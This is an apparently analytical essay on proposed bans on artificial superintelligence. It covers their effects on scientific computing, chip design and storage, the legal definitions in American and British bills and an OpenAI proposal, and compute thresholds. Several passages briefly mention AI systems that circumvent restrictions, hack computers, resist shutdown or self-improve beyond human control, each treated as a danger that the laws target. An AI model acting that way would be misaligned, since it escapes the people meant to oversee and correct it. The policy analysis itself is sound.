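That machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, China, performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second using only CPUs. It is evidence that a country can do science at the highest level without AI chips. By TOP500's figures, LineShine does only about 15% less computing per unit of energy than El Capitan, the American machine in second place, which uses AMD accelerators. LineShine also leads on HPCG, a second test that resembles the calculations in many physical simulations more closely than the main test does. Japan's Fugaku, which also has no accelerators, ranks ninth on the main list but third on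 HPCG.

But most countries cannot design their own processors as China did for LineShine. Replacing the accelerators in nearly 300 machines would take years, and scientists would have to rewrite much of their software. A ban that confiscated GPUs would seriously damage physics, chemistry and climate research, at least for a while.

No prominent recent treaty draft or bill would confiscate scientists' supercomputers, but inspectors would have trouble telling a scientific machine from an AI one. The main difference is numerical precision. Simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen decimal digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI training can use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which AI chips process far faster. A SoftBank machine with Nvidia's B200 chips ran 24.4 times as fast on TOP500's mixed-precision test as on the standard one,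 while LineShine ran only 3.6 times as fast.

A machine can therefore look modest as a scientific computer and still be very powerful for AI. Lux, which the US Department of Energy runs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, entered the November list in 14th place. It has more than 4,000 AMD GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), and performs 317 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic. In the 8-bit arithmetic of AI training, its peak is 20 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate it would reach the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours, or in a day and a half at a more realistic 40% of the peak.

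Much of the laboratory's work is AI research, so inspectors could not exempt Lux simply because it belongs to scientists. Half of Lux's time goes to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that an executive order set up in November 2025. Its aims include training scientific models on government data and building AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

The draft treaty would put such supercomputers under monitoring along with commercial data centres, since it forbids more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic, and the slowest machine on the November list performs nearly three times as many. Every supercomputer on the list built from H100s would therefore be over the limit, and scientists could keep these machines only if they let inspectors in.

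A halt might even help scientists buy computers. Only 27 machines on the November TOP500 list are new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that TOP500 blames the AI boom, because the largest cloud companies buy so much of the available memory and other components. Five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they stopped building for frontier training, prices would probably fall and laboratories could get chips more easily. The benefit might not last, though, because the same companies pay for most of the development of new GPUs. With fewer orders, chipmakers would bring out new generations more slowly, which would eventually affect scientists too.

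### Data storage

A storage drive corrects its own errors, adapts to wear and may give warning before it fails. This sounds like AI, and manufacturers sometimes advertise it that way, but most of it is mathematics from the 1960s. On a hard disk it works roughly like this:

1. When a computer saves a file, a small processor in the drive, the controller, divides the data into blocks and adds check bits to each. Most modern drives use a low-density parity-check code, which the American engineer Robert Gallager invented around 1960. Each check covers a chosen set of bits, and the controller sets the check bits so that every set contains an even number of ones.
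2. When the computer wants the file back, the drive's head picks up a weak, noisy signal in which neighbouring bits blur into one another. A filter sharpens the signal, and a detector works out the most probable sequence of ones and zeros.
3. The controller then tests the checks. If some sets contain an odd number of ones, it changes its estimate of the bits that appear in the most failed checks, and tests again until every check passes.
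4. If this does not work, the controller moves the head slightly and reads the block again. Once it has recovered the data, it can copy them to a healthier part of the disk.

A flash drive stores bits as electric charge, which leaks away over time. When a read fails, the drive's controller tries again after changing the voltage it uses to tell one level of charge from another. The controller also spreads new data across the drive so that no part wears out early.

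A storage service has to survive the loss of whole drives. The simplest way is to add a parity block. Suppose three drives hold 1011, 0110 and 1100. A fourth drive holds 0001, chosen so that each of the four columns contains an even number of ones. If the second drive fails, the service can recover 0110 from the other three, because no other value gives every column an even number of ones. Reed–Solomon codes, which also date from 1960, can handle several failures at once. The storage company Backblaze has spread each file over 20 drives, 17 for data and three for parity, so that any three could fail without losing data.

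None of these error-correcting codes uses machine learning, and engineers can prove how many errors each one will correct. A ban on AI would affect them only if it were very carelessly worded.

The filter in the second step is a harder case, because it adapts. Each drive is slightly different, so the controller adjusts the filter's weights by a rule such as

new weight = old weight + (step size × error × input),

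where the error is the difference between the signal that the filter should have produced and the one it did produce. The American engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published this rule in 1960 for one of the first neural networks. Developers train language models in essentially the same way, though the drive has perhaps a dozen weights where a language model has hundreds of billions. A law that defined AI as software that adjusts itself in response to data would therefore cover nearly every hard disk in the world.

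Storage companies do use machine learning to predict drive failures. Drives record counts of problems, such as the number of damaged sectors they have replaced. Backblaze found in 2016 that 76.7% of its failed drives had a count above zero on at least one of five such measures, compared with 4.2% of its working drives. Because most drives do not fail, a rule that flags every drive with a count above zero on any of the five would flag mostly healthy ones. If 150 drives out of 10,000 fail in a year, the rule would catch 115 of them and also flag more than 400 healthy ones.

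A learned model can combine many measures and follow how they change. In 2021 Google and the drive maker Seagate reported that their model was right about 98% of the drives it flagged but caught only 35% of those that later failed repeatedly. These are the companies' own figures, from their own drives. They suggest that machine learning greatly reduces false alarms but still misses most failures. Without it, a storage service would replace more drives after they broke and fewer before, and the parity blocks would protect the data in the meantime. The models are small and cheap to train, but they need retraining whenever a new type of drive arrives. A ban on all machine learning would therefore make them useless within a few years, even if the service could keep the old ones.

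### Chip design and manufacture

Chip design depends on software more than data storage does. No person could arrange billions of transistors by hand. Engineers write code describing what the chip should do, and software turns that code into logic gates, places and connects them, and checks the result. Most of these programs use ordinary algorithms, but companies have been adding machine-learning models to every stage.

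The best-known and most disputed example is Google's method for laying out chips. One task in chip layout is to place the large blocks, mostly memory, so that the wires between them are short and not too crowded. In simulated annealing, a traditional method, a program moves blocks at random and keeps the moves that improve the layout. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a move that makes the layout worse, but it does so less often as it goes on. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described an alternative in *Nature*. Their neural network places one block at a time, gets a score for the finished layout, and learns to make choices that lead to good scores. They reported that it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in less than six hours, and that Google had used it for its own AI chips.

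Outside researchers could not check this directly because Google did not release the chip designs. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), a team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from Google's published code and tried it on public designs, where simulated annealing and a commercial tool usually did better. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher then at Synopsys, which sells design software, argued in a 2024 article that the original paper's claims did not hold up.

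Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not trained the network on other chips beforehand, although the method depends on learning from experience, and had given it much less computing power. They also objected that the public designs were for older manufacturing processes. *Nature* investigated the original paper and let it stand, with an addendum. Google says it has used the method in three generations of its chips, with larger gains each time.

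The San Diego comparison does not refute Google's result, because the missing training is a serious flaw. But by the end of 2024 no independent group had reproduced the claimed advantage over the best conventional tools, and Google's use of its own method shows only that it works well enough to be worth using. The dispute hardly matters for a ban on frontier training, since chip designers could keep using the method if Google is right and could do without it if its critics are right. The original network trained for 48 hours on 20 GPUs, which comes to at most about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a twenty-fifth of the treaty's lower threshold.

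Claims by the companies that sell design software are harder still to assess. Synopsys offers a program that uses machine learning to search through the thousands of possible settings of its other tools. In 2023 the company announced that customers had finished 100 commercial chips with the program, and claimed power savings of up to 25%. That figure is the best case, and such savings are usually measured against the customer's own earlier attempt. Software licences in this industry have long restricted the publication of benchmarks, so there are few independent tests. The program probably does save engineers a lot of time, since it can run the tedious search through settings overnight.

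Verification means checking that a design does what it should before anyone spends millions of dollars making it. Engineers simulate the design with large numbers of test cases, and for critical parts they use programs that run ordinary algorithms to prove mathematically that an error cannot occur. Learned models help to choose which tests to run first, and general language models have begun to help with the writing. In 2023 Nvidia described ChipNeMo, a set of models it made by further training Meta's Llama 2 on its own design documents and code. Its engineers used them to answer questions, write scripts and summarise bug reports. Training the largest Llama 2 took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, just below the treaty's upper limit. But if Nvidia based a later assistant on a more powerful model, the American bill's ban on fine-tuning covered systems could stop the company from adapting that model.

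Lithography, the printing of the circuit onto silicon, depends more on AI chips than on AI. A machine shines light through or off a patterned mask, and the light spreads at the edges, so a mask with the exact shape of the circuit would print a blurred version of it. Engineers calculate how to distort the mask so that the blurring produces the right shape, which takes an enormous amount of conventional physics computation. Nvidia claims that 500 of its GPU systems, containing 4,000 H100s, can do the work of 40,000 CPU systems, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has adopted Nvidia's software for these calculations. Nvidia adds that a learned model can double the speed by making a good first guess, which the physics calculation then refines. A factory would lose some time without the learned model, but without the GPUs it would have to go back to using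 far more of the slower CPU systems.

A chip factory would probably need a licence or an inspector under any scheme that counts GPUs. A scheme that regulates learned models would mostly not affect the factory, though the British bill might be an exception because it has a clause on hardware designed by AI.

### General models as research assistants

The uses described so far mostly involve models built for one purpose, but scientists have also begun to rely on general ones. A narrow ban would affect the most scientists through their use of these general models. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated in *Science Advances* in 2025 that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, based on the sudden popularity of words that chatbots favour, such as "delves". This is evidence only of help with writing, which is useful to a researcher with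 poor English but not essential to biology.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, contributes to the research itself. It uses the company's Gemini models to generate changes to a computer program, tests each version automatically, and keeps the best ones as the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method used since 1969. It also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

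An exemption for research assistants would be difficult to write, as AlphaEvolve shows. It used the same kind of search to contribute to mathematics, electronics and the next frontier model. A government could allow the first two uses and forbid the third, but it would have to know what people were asking the system to do. The Genesis Mission's agents would raise the same difficulty if they became good at automating research, since AI development is research too.

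Under the draft treaty, scientists could keep the general models they already had, so nothing would stop working on the first day. But the models would slowly go out of date, because their training data would not include later discoveries, and they would write code for old versions of other people's software. Users could partly make up for this by including recent papers with each question. Developers could also train replacements below 10²⁴ FLOP, but these would be weaker than the best models now in use unless training methods improved, and the treaty restricts research into improving them.

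The narrow models would also need retraining. Forecasters have to retrain a weather model as the climate and their instruments change, and physicists have to retrain a jet tagger when they upgrade the detector. Most of these runs use less than 10²² FLOP, so the treaty would not restrict them.

Kurzweil's warning therefore does not apply to a ban of this kind. People would still produce forecasts and use disk drives and particle detectors, and chip factories would keep operating with inspectors on site. Developers of the largest biological models would need an exemption or have to train smaller ones, and people working on medium-sized models would face delays. The greatest loss would be the help scientists could have had from general models more capable than today's. Nobody can measure that loss in advance, but it may be the loss that matters most to someone with an incurable disease. Kurzweil's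 other objection, that relinquishment means giving up cures, still applies.

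## Defining the prohibited system in law

A law against superintelligence has to describe a system that nobody has built. Drafters have tried three ways. An outcome definition covers any system that could do a certain kind of harm, such as overpowering humanity. A capability definition covers any system whose abilities reach a certain level compared with people's. A precursor definition covers an earlier ability, resource or activity that could lead to superintelligence. The American and British bills both mix these approaches, which affects who could go to prison and how much a developer could know in advance about whether its work would break the law.

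### Outcomes, capabilities and precursors

People want a ban because they fear losing control of AI, and outcome definitions address that fear most directly by prohibiting systems that could take control. Casar described his target this way in September, when, according to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he said he wanted to ban AI so powerful that "it goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off".

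It would be hard to prove in court that a system is able to overpower people. A developer cannot calculate before training whether the finished system will have that ability, and nobody can safely find out afterwards by letting it try. If it overthrew the government, there might be no court left to hear the case. Testers can check in a simulation whether a system breaks into computers or deceives people, but they then have to judge whether those skills would let it overpower people in the real world, and expert witnesses would disagree about that.

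In a 2025 post, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argues that regulation has to act before harm occurs. The law already does this in other dangerous fields by penalising risky conditions whether or not anyone intended or caused an injury. Courts can tolerate vague terms in ordinary criminal law because one wrong decision does not end civilisation. For AI, she wants thresholds as definite as those in nuclear arms control, which are based on quantities of material and ranges of missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount that might be enough to make a bomb.

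Her argument is a little too strong. A law can forbid building a system that could overpower a government, just as police can arrest someone for making a bomb that never goes off. An outcome definition works well against a company that announces it is trying to build such a system, because prosecutors can prove intent from its own statements, but badly against one that says it is building a better programming assistant and does not know what else the assistant will be able to do. The nuclear comparison also has a weakness, because physicists know roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, while nobody knows which skills, in what amounts, make a superintelligence.

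Capability definitions are easier to test, since examiners can give a system and a group of people the same tasks. But lawmakers must decide which people and which tasks to use. AI systems have very uneven abilities, and one that proves difficult theorems may fail at something a child can do. The result also depends on how much time and computing power the examiners allow. Examiners can test a system only after the developer has trained it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley, would have the Secretary of Energy set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. The programme would give officials regular test results, but they would still have to decide what score to forbid.

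A developer can know more in advance about precursors. A company knows how many chips it is about to use and whether it has put an AI system in charge of its experiments. It can discover other precursors, such as skill at hacking, only by testing a trained model, but it can do so while the model is still well short of superintelligence. However, a precursor rule also covers many systems and projects that would never have led to superintelligence.

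### The American bill

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways, and a system needs to meet only one. The capability definition covers a system that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The outcome definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

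The capability definition sets a low bar because a system only has to match people at a broad range of tasks, rather than greatly exceed them at nearly all. This standard is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, OpenAI was already selling a system that meets the definition. Brockman would presumably be more cautious about making such statements if they could be used as evidence against him.

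Without the clause about easy modification, a company could comply by training a model to refuse certain tasks, even though anyone with a copy of its weights could undo the refusals with a little more training. But the clause makes developers responsible for what other people might do to their models, and it is hard to say in advance how much work counts as "easy".

The bill's precursor clause is likely to matter more than either definition, because a system would probably show a precursor long before it became superintelligent. As Del Schlangen describes it in the libertarian magazine Reason, the clause defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one, and it counts use only inside a company as deployment. The first precursor listed is the capacity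 to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

The pause is separate from these prohibitions and could not end until the new cabinet-level agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. An expert board would advise it.

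Individuals who violated the bill could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer could therefore go to prison for ignoring an obvious risk that a model would have one of the six characteristics, even if they didn't intend it to.

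### Whether the bill bans today's models

Schlangen's main objection, published in Reason on 19 November, is that the bill would outlaw systems that AI companies already use. He cites the sponsors' statement in a September press release that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. He accepts that people could argue about whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, but he says that "automate" has no such qualifier.

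A press release would not settle the bill's meaning in court. A judge would have to decide whether automating research means doing some of it or all of it. Software has automated parts of AI research for years, for example by testing different training settings. If automating a part is enough, the bill covers far more than frontier models. The words "or greatly accelerate" would also add almost nothing, because a system that greatly accelerates research usually does so by taking over part of it. American courts tend to avoid interpretations that make words in a statute redundant, and they often resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. A defence lawyer could therefore make a good case that "automate" means carrying out the whole process. If the court agreed, the prosecution would have to rely on "greatly accelerate".

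The best evidence about acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research and published its assessment on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

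These figures give a rough lower estimate of AI's effect. A pace 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 90%. If AI caused just over half of that increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.45 times the old one. The same calculation at the bottom of METR's range gives 1.25 times. Both estimates assume that the causes simply add up, and both leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

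Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Both figures could be accurate, since a researcher may write code 12 times as fast and still wait a week for a training run to finish. But the employees' estimate is weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and partly because people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. At a trial, the jury would still have to decide whether "greatly" refers to the prosecution's figure of 12 or the defence's 1.25.

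A trial would raise another problem. METR measured the progress of a company, but the bill concerns the capacity of a single system. Anthropic was using several unreleased models, and a jury would have to work out how much any one of them had contributed. Even Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who agrees with many of METR's conclusions, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He also defends Anthropic's decision to redact much of the report, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Prosecutors could demand the redacted parts, but a small developer trying to work out whether its own model was legal could not.

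Even so, Schlangen is probably right that the bill covers some current systems, though "greatly accelerate" supports his claim better than "automate" does. A model that helps to double the pace of a leading AI company has greatly accelerated research in the ordinary sense of the words. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

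Sanders and Casar do not seem to have answered the objection publicly. They may want the most powerful current systems out of use, in which case they would not regard it as an objection. Or they may expect the new agency to supervise the removal of the forbidden abilities and let companies keep the rest of the model. But AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, and no one knows how to remove a model's ability to do that research without also removing its ability to program. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presented the bill as a way to stop companies "building machines humans cannot control", a description that most voters would probably not apply to a programming assistant.

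### A narrower bill on self-improvement

Casar is considering a smaller bill. The day after METR published its assessment, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better AI systems. According to Reason, he said in a podcast interview released on 11 November that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. That support could matter a great deal if Trump vetoed a bill.

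A pared-down bill would need a better definition of the prohibited system than the current, longer bill has. The current bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. Casar referred the interviewer to that bill when asked how a ban would work.

The Indian Express describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention. Anthropic would not be violating a law that used this definition, because METR found that human researchers were still in control and used AI mainly as a research assistant, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. A company could also stay within the law by keeping one researcher involved. If it stopped needing that researcher, the law would apply only after the dangerous process had begun.

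A looser definition could cover AI that does most of the work. It would apply earlier but require a way to measure "most". McCandlish's uncertainty suggests this would be difficult even with full access to a company's data. The British bill avoids the measurement by basing its definition on who makes the decisions.

### The British bill

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026, may differ in places from the version that Sobel introduced in September. The draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". That covers chatbots, weather models and perhaps even the self-adjusting filter in a hard disk. But making or owning an AI system would not be an offence in itself, and the draft uses this broad definition as the basis for narrower ones.

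The draft defines superintelligence entirely by outcome and does not mention human intelligence. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Prosecutors would therefore not have to wait for the damage to occur. But the definition could cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent. An adaptive computer virus that evaded the intelligence services and shut down power stations might qualify even if it could do nothing else.

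Because it would be so hard to prove that a system meets this definition, much of the draft concerns precursors, in three categories:

- Resources are inputs that officials can measure. The Home Secretary must include compute, meaning the capacity of chips intended mainly for AI. Suppliers that the Home Secretary designates must record their customers, how much each one uses and, if they know it, for what purpose.
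- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The Home Secretary must include cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A system has a skill only if it can use it independently, with people playing no more than a nominal part or just carrying out its instructions.
- Accelerants are research aims that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary must include automated AI research and development.

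These rules would have no practical effect until the Home Secretary issued the regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for doing so.

Using a resource would remain legal under supervision, while intentionally pursuing an accelerant could bring a life sentence. For skills, developers would have to take precautions that the Home Secretary prescribes, such as filtering their training data and not rewarding a model for behaviour that builds a forbidden skill. Anyone who failed to take them without a reasonable excuse would face a fine. Anyone who deliberately tried to materially improve a skill would commit the main offence, facilitating the development of superintelligence, which also carries up to life imprisonment. If a skill improved unintentionally, a court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, but the prosecution would still have to show that the developer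 failed to consider the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have.

A company training a better programming model would have trouble with this. Good programmers find flaws in software, and hackers use those flaws to break into computers, so a model that is better at programming will probably be better at hacking. The draft counts an improvement as material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase. The presumption would therefore apply to almost every new frontier model, and the company's best protection would be to have followed the prescribed precautions. The Home Secretary would largely decide how much frontier training could continue in Britain by making those precautions strict or lenient. The draft does require a published explanation of why each precaution should work and why none goes further than necessary, with a review at least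 every six months.

Two of the enforcement powers would make up for some of the uncertainty in the definitions. Inspectors could test a system without letting its developer watch or keep the results, so the developer could not train the next version to pass the same tests. If a system's skill was approaching a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the developer had broken no rule. This second power would let officials deal with dangers the drafters did not foresee, but it would leave a great deal to one minister's judgement.

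Under the draft, a person charged with intentionally developing or facilitating superintelligence could not argue in defense that the work was meant to be beneficial, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it supported research for other purposes. For example, a biologist who lets an AI agent redesign and retrain a protein model could face prosecution even if the aim was to understand proteins, because the agent would be choosing training methods for an AI system, which the draft lists as automated AI research.

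Drafting errors would also cause trouble in a criminal trial. The section on penalties for ignoring the precautions refers to an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection is about reviewing the rules, and the offence is in 13(9).

### A firm whose AI designs a chip

To see how differently the two bills would work, suppose a chip design firm in Cambridge, England, wants to make a processor for AI data centres. Its engineers give an AI agent targets for speed, power use and cost. The agent chooses the architecture, writes the code that describes the circuits, arranges them on the chip and tests the result. The engineers look only at the finished design before sending it to a factory.

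Under ControlAI's draft, a court would ask roughly these questions:

1. Is the agent an AI system? It is, because its developers did not specify in advance what it would do.
2. Is this AI research and development? Section 6 includes designing, testing or manufacturing specialised hardware "primarily intended for the training, deployment or operation of AI systems", so it is. A phone processor with a small AI component would probably fall outside.
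3. Did the agent act with material autonomy? It did if it determined or materially influenced the designs or methods and nobody had specified or approved them before each material stage. The engineers approved the design before manufacture, but not the architecture before the agent began on the circuits.
4. Did the firm act intentionally? It chose to let the agent do the work, and the offence does not require it to want superintelligence.

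The firm would probably be guilty. Its managers could go to prison for life, and the firm could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Renting computers abroad would not protect it, because the draft applies if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place in the United Kingdom.

By definition, an accelerant must make superintelligence significantly more likely, so the firm's best defence would be that one more processor does not. The defence would fail if the test were applied to automated AI research in general rather than to each project, and it is unclear which approach a court would take.

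The firm could avoid the problem by having an engineer approve the agent's plans before each stage. But the draft sets no standard for how carefully the engineer has to read them. For the skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count. The draft has no such wording for automated research, so an engineer who approved hundreds of pages without understanding them might satisfy the rule. A judge could decide that this was not real approval, but a criminal law should not leave such an important point open.

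The American bill would treat an identical firm in Texas differently, because its precursor clause depends on what the system can do, not on how people use it. If the agent is a general model that can run AI experiments well enough to greatly accelerate research, the bill would prohibit anyone from possessing it. The engineers' approval would make no difference, and the firm's investors might also be liable for funding it. If the agent is a narrow program that only arranges circuits, the firm is probably safe. A prosecutor could argue that better chips accelerate AI research, but the effect is indirect and would be hard to attribute to one program.

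| What the firm does | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| A general agent designs an AI chip and engineers check only the finished design | Probably an offence | Forbidden if the agent can greatly accelerate AI research |
| The same agent designs an AI chip and an engineer approves each stage beforehand | Probably lawful | Forbidden on the same condition |
| A narrow layout program arranges an AI chip and an engineer approves each stage beforehand | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
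| The general agent designs a chip for car brakes with no approval | Probably lawful | Forbidden on the same condition |

The British rule is easier for an honest firm to follow, because the firm can know before it starts whether an engineer will approve each stage, but the rule is also easier to evade. The American rule would take the agent away from people designing car brakes, and a firm could not be sure its agent was legal until somebody had measured how much the agent accelerated AI research.

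### OpenAI's limit relative to people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed another kind of capability limit. It called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning that it shared its makers' goals. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI offered this as the basis for shared standards among developers and did not propose criminal penalties.

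The company would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers divide a text into tokens and record the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N) / N.

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, H is 2 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity is the right measure to track because most of what AI models can do comes from training them to predict a very large body of text.

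The two bills lack a number that developers can monitor during training and estimate beforehand from smaller runs. Perplexity would provide one, so a company would know when it was getting close to the limit. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute does not. For this reason, a METR employee who writes under the name Tenobrus considered it much better than compute alone, though not necessarily the right measure for controlling the pace of development.

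One of Mowshowitz's two objections in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses whatever post-training adds. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A legal limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

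His second objection is that scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total error of 1,000 bits (the sum of the logarithms in the formula before dividing by N). If one company's software splits the page into 500 tokens, its model's perplexity is 2², or 4, while if the other's splits it into 400, its model's perplexity is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. A regulator could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead. It would also need test pages that neither company had used in training, and would have to keep them secret.

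Perplexity is also a poor way to compare AI with people. Experiments in 2022 found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even small language models of the time, though those models could not do most people's jobs. To set a limit "relative to people", a regulator would have to know which abilities appear at which perplexity. Yudkowsky wrote in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody had made such a prediction for any of the models on it. The regulator would therefore have to rely mostly on the other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity, and these have the same weaknesses as any capability test.

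OpenAI suggests that monitorability, or how well people can observe and understand what a model is doing, should determine whether developers may pass the first threshold. It says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This would make the limit a conditional pause, like the one in the October 2025 petition but with a more technical condition. OpenAI has not named a number for the limit. Pachocki did not specify what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, according to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Sam Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

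## Limiting training by the amount of computation

A compute threshold prohibits or regulates any training run that uses more than a set number of operations. A developer can check whether a run is legal before starting it by multiplying a few numbers, because the threshold does not depend on how intelligent or dangerous the model turns out to be. Most detailed proposals for a ban include a threshold for this reason, though their drafters agree that it is only a proxy for what they want to prevent.

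### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute, which gave the figure for the DNA model Evo 2, is

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training. Of the six operations for each parameter and token, the chips use two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards.

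In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 2,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would take about three months to train the model.

Because the formula multiplies N by D, a threshold does not by itself limit the size of a model. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens, or one with 8 billion parameters on 21 trillion. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that using about 20 tokens per parameter produces the best model for a given amount of compute. The best model under this limit would therefore have roughly 90 billion parameters.

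A law would have to settle some details that the formula leaves open, such as which parameters to count. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which the company based R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. Counting those 37 billion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting all of them gives about 6 × 10²⁵, which overstates the computation performed by a factor of 18.

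The law must also define an operation, because chips can do more 8-bit operations than 16-bit ones in the same time. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations in the format the developer used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now do most of their training in 16 or 8 bits, so a company could argue that the proposed treaty doesn't cover nearly all of its training.

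### The proposed limits

Andrea Miotti's draft treaty and the one by Scher and colleagues both prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but they differ in how they treat existing models and smaller runs. The pause in the American bill would reportedly begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*.

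| Threshold (FLOP) | Proposal | Rule above the threshold | Example below | Example above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
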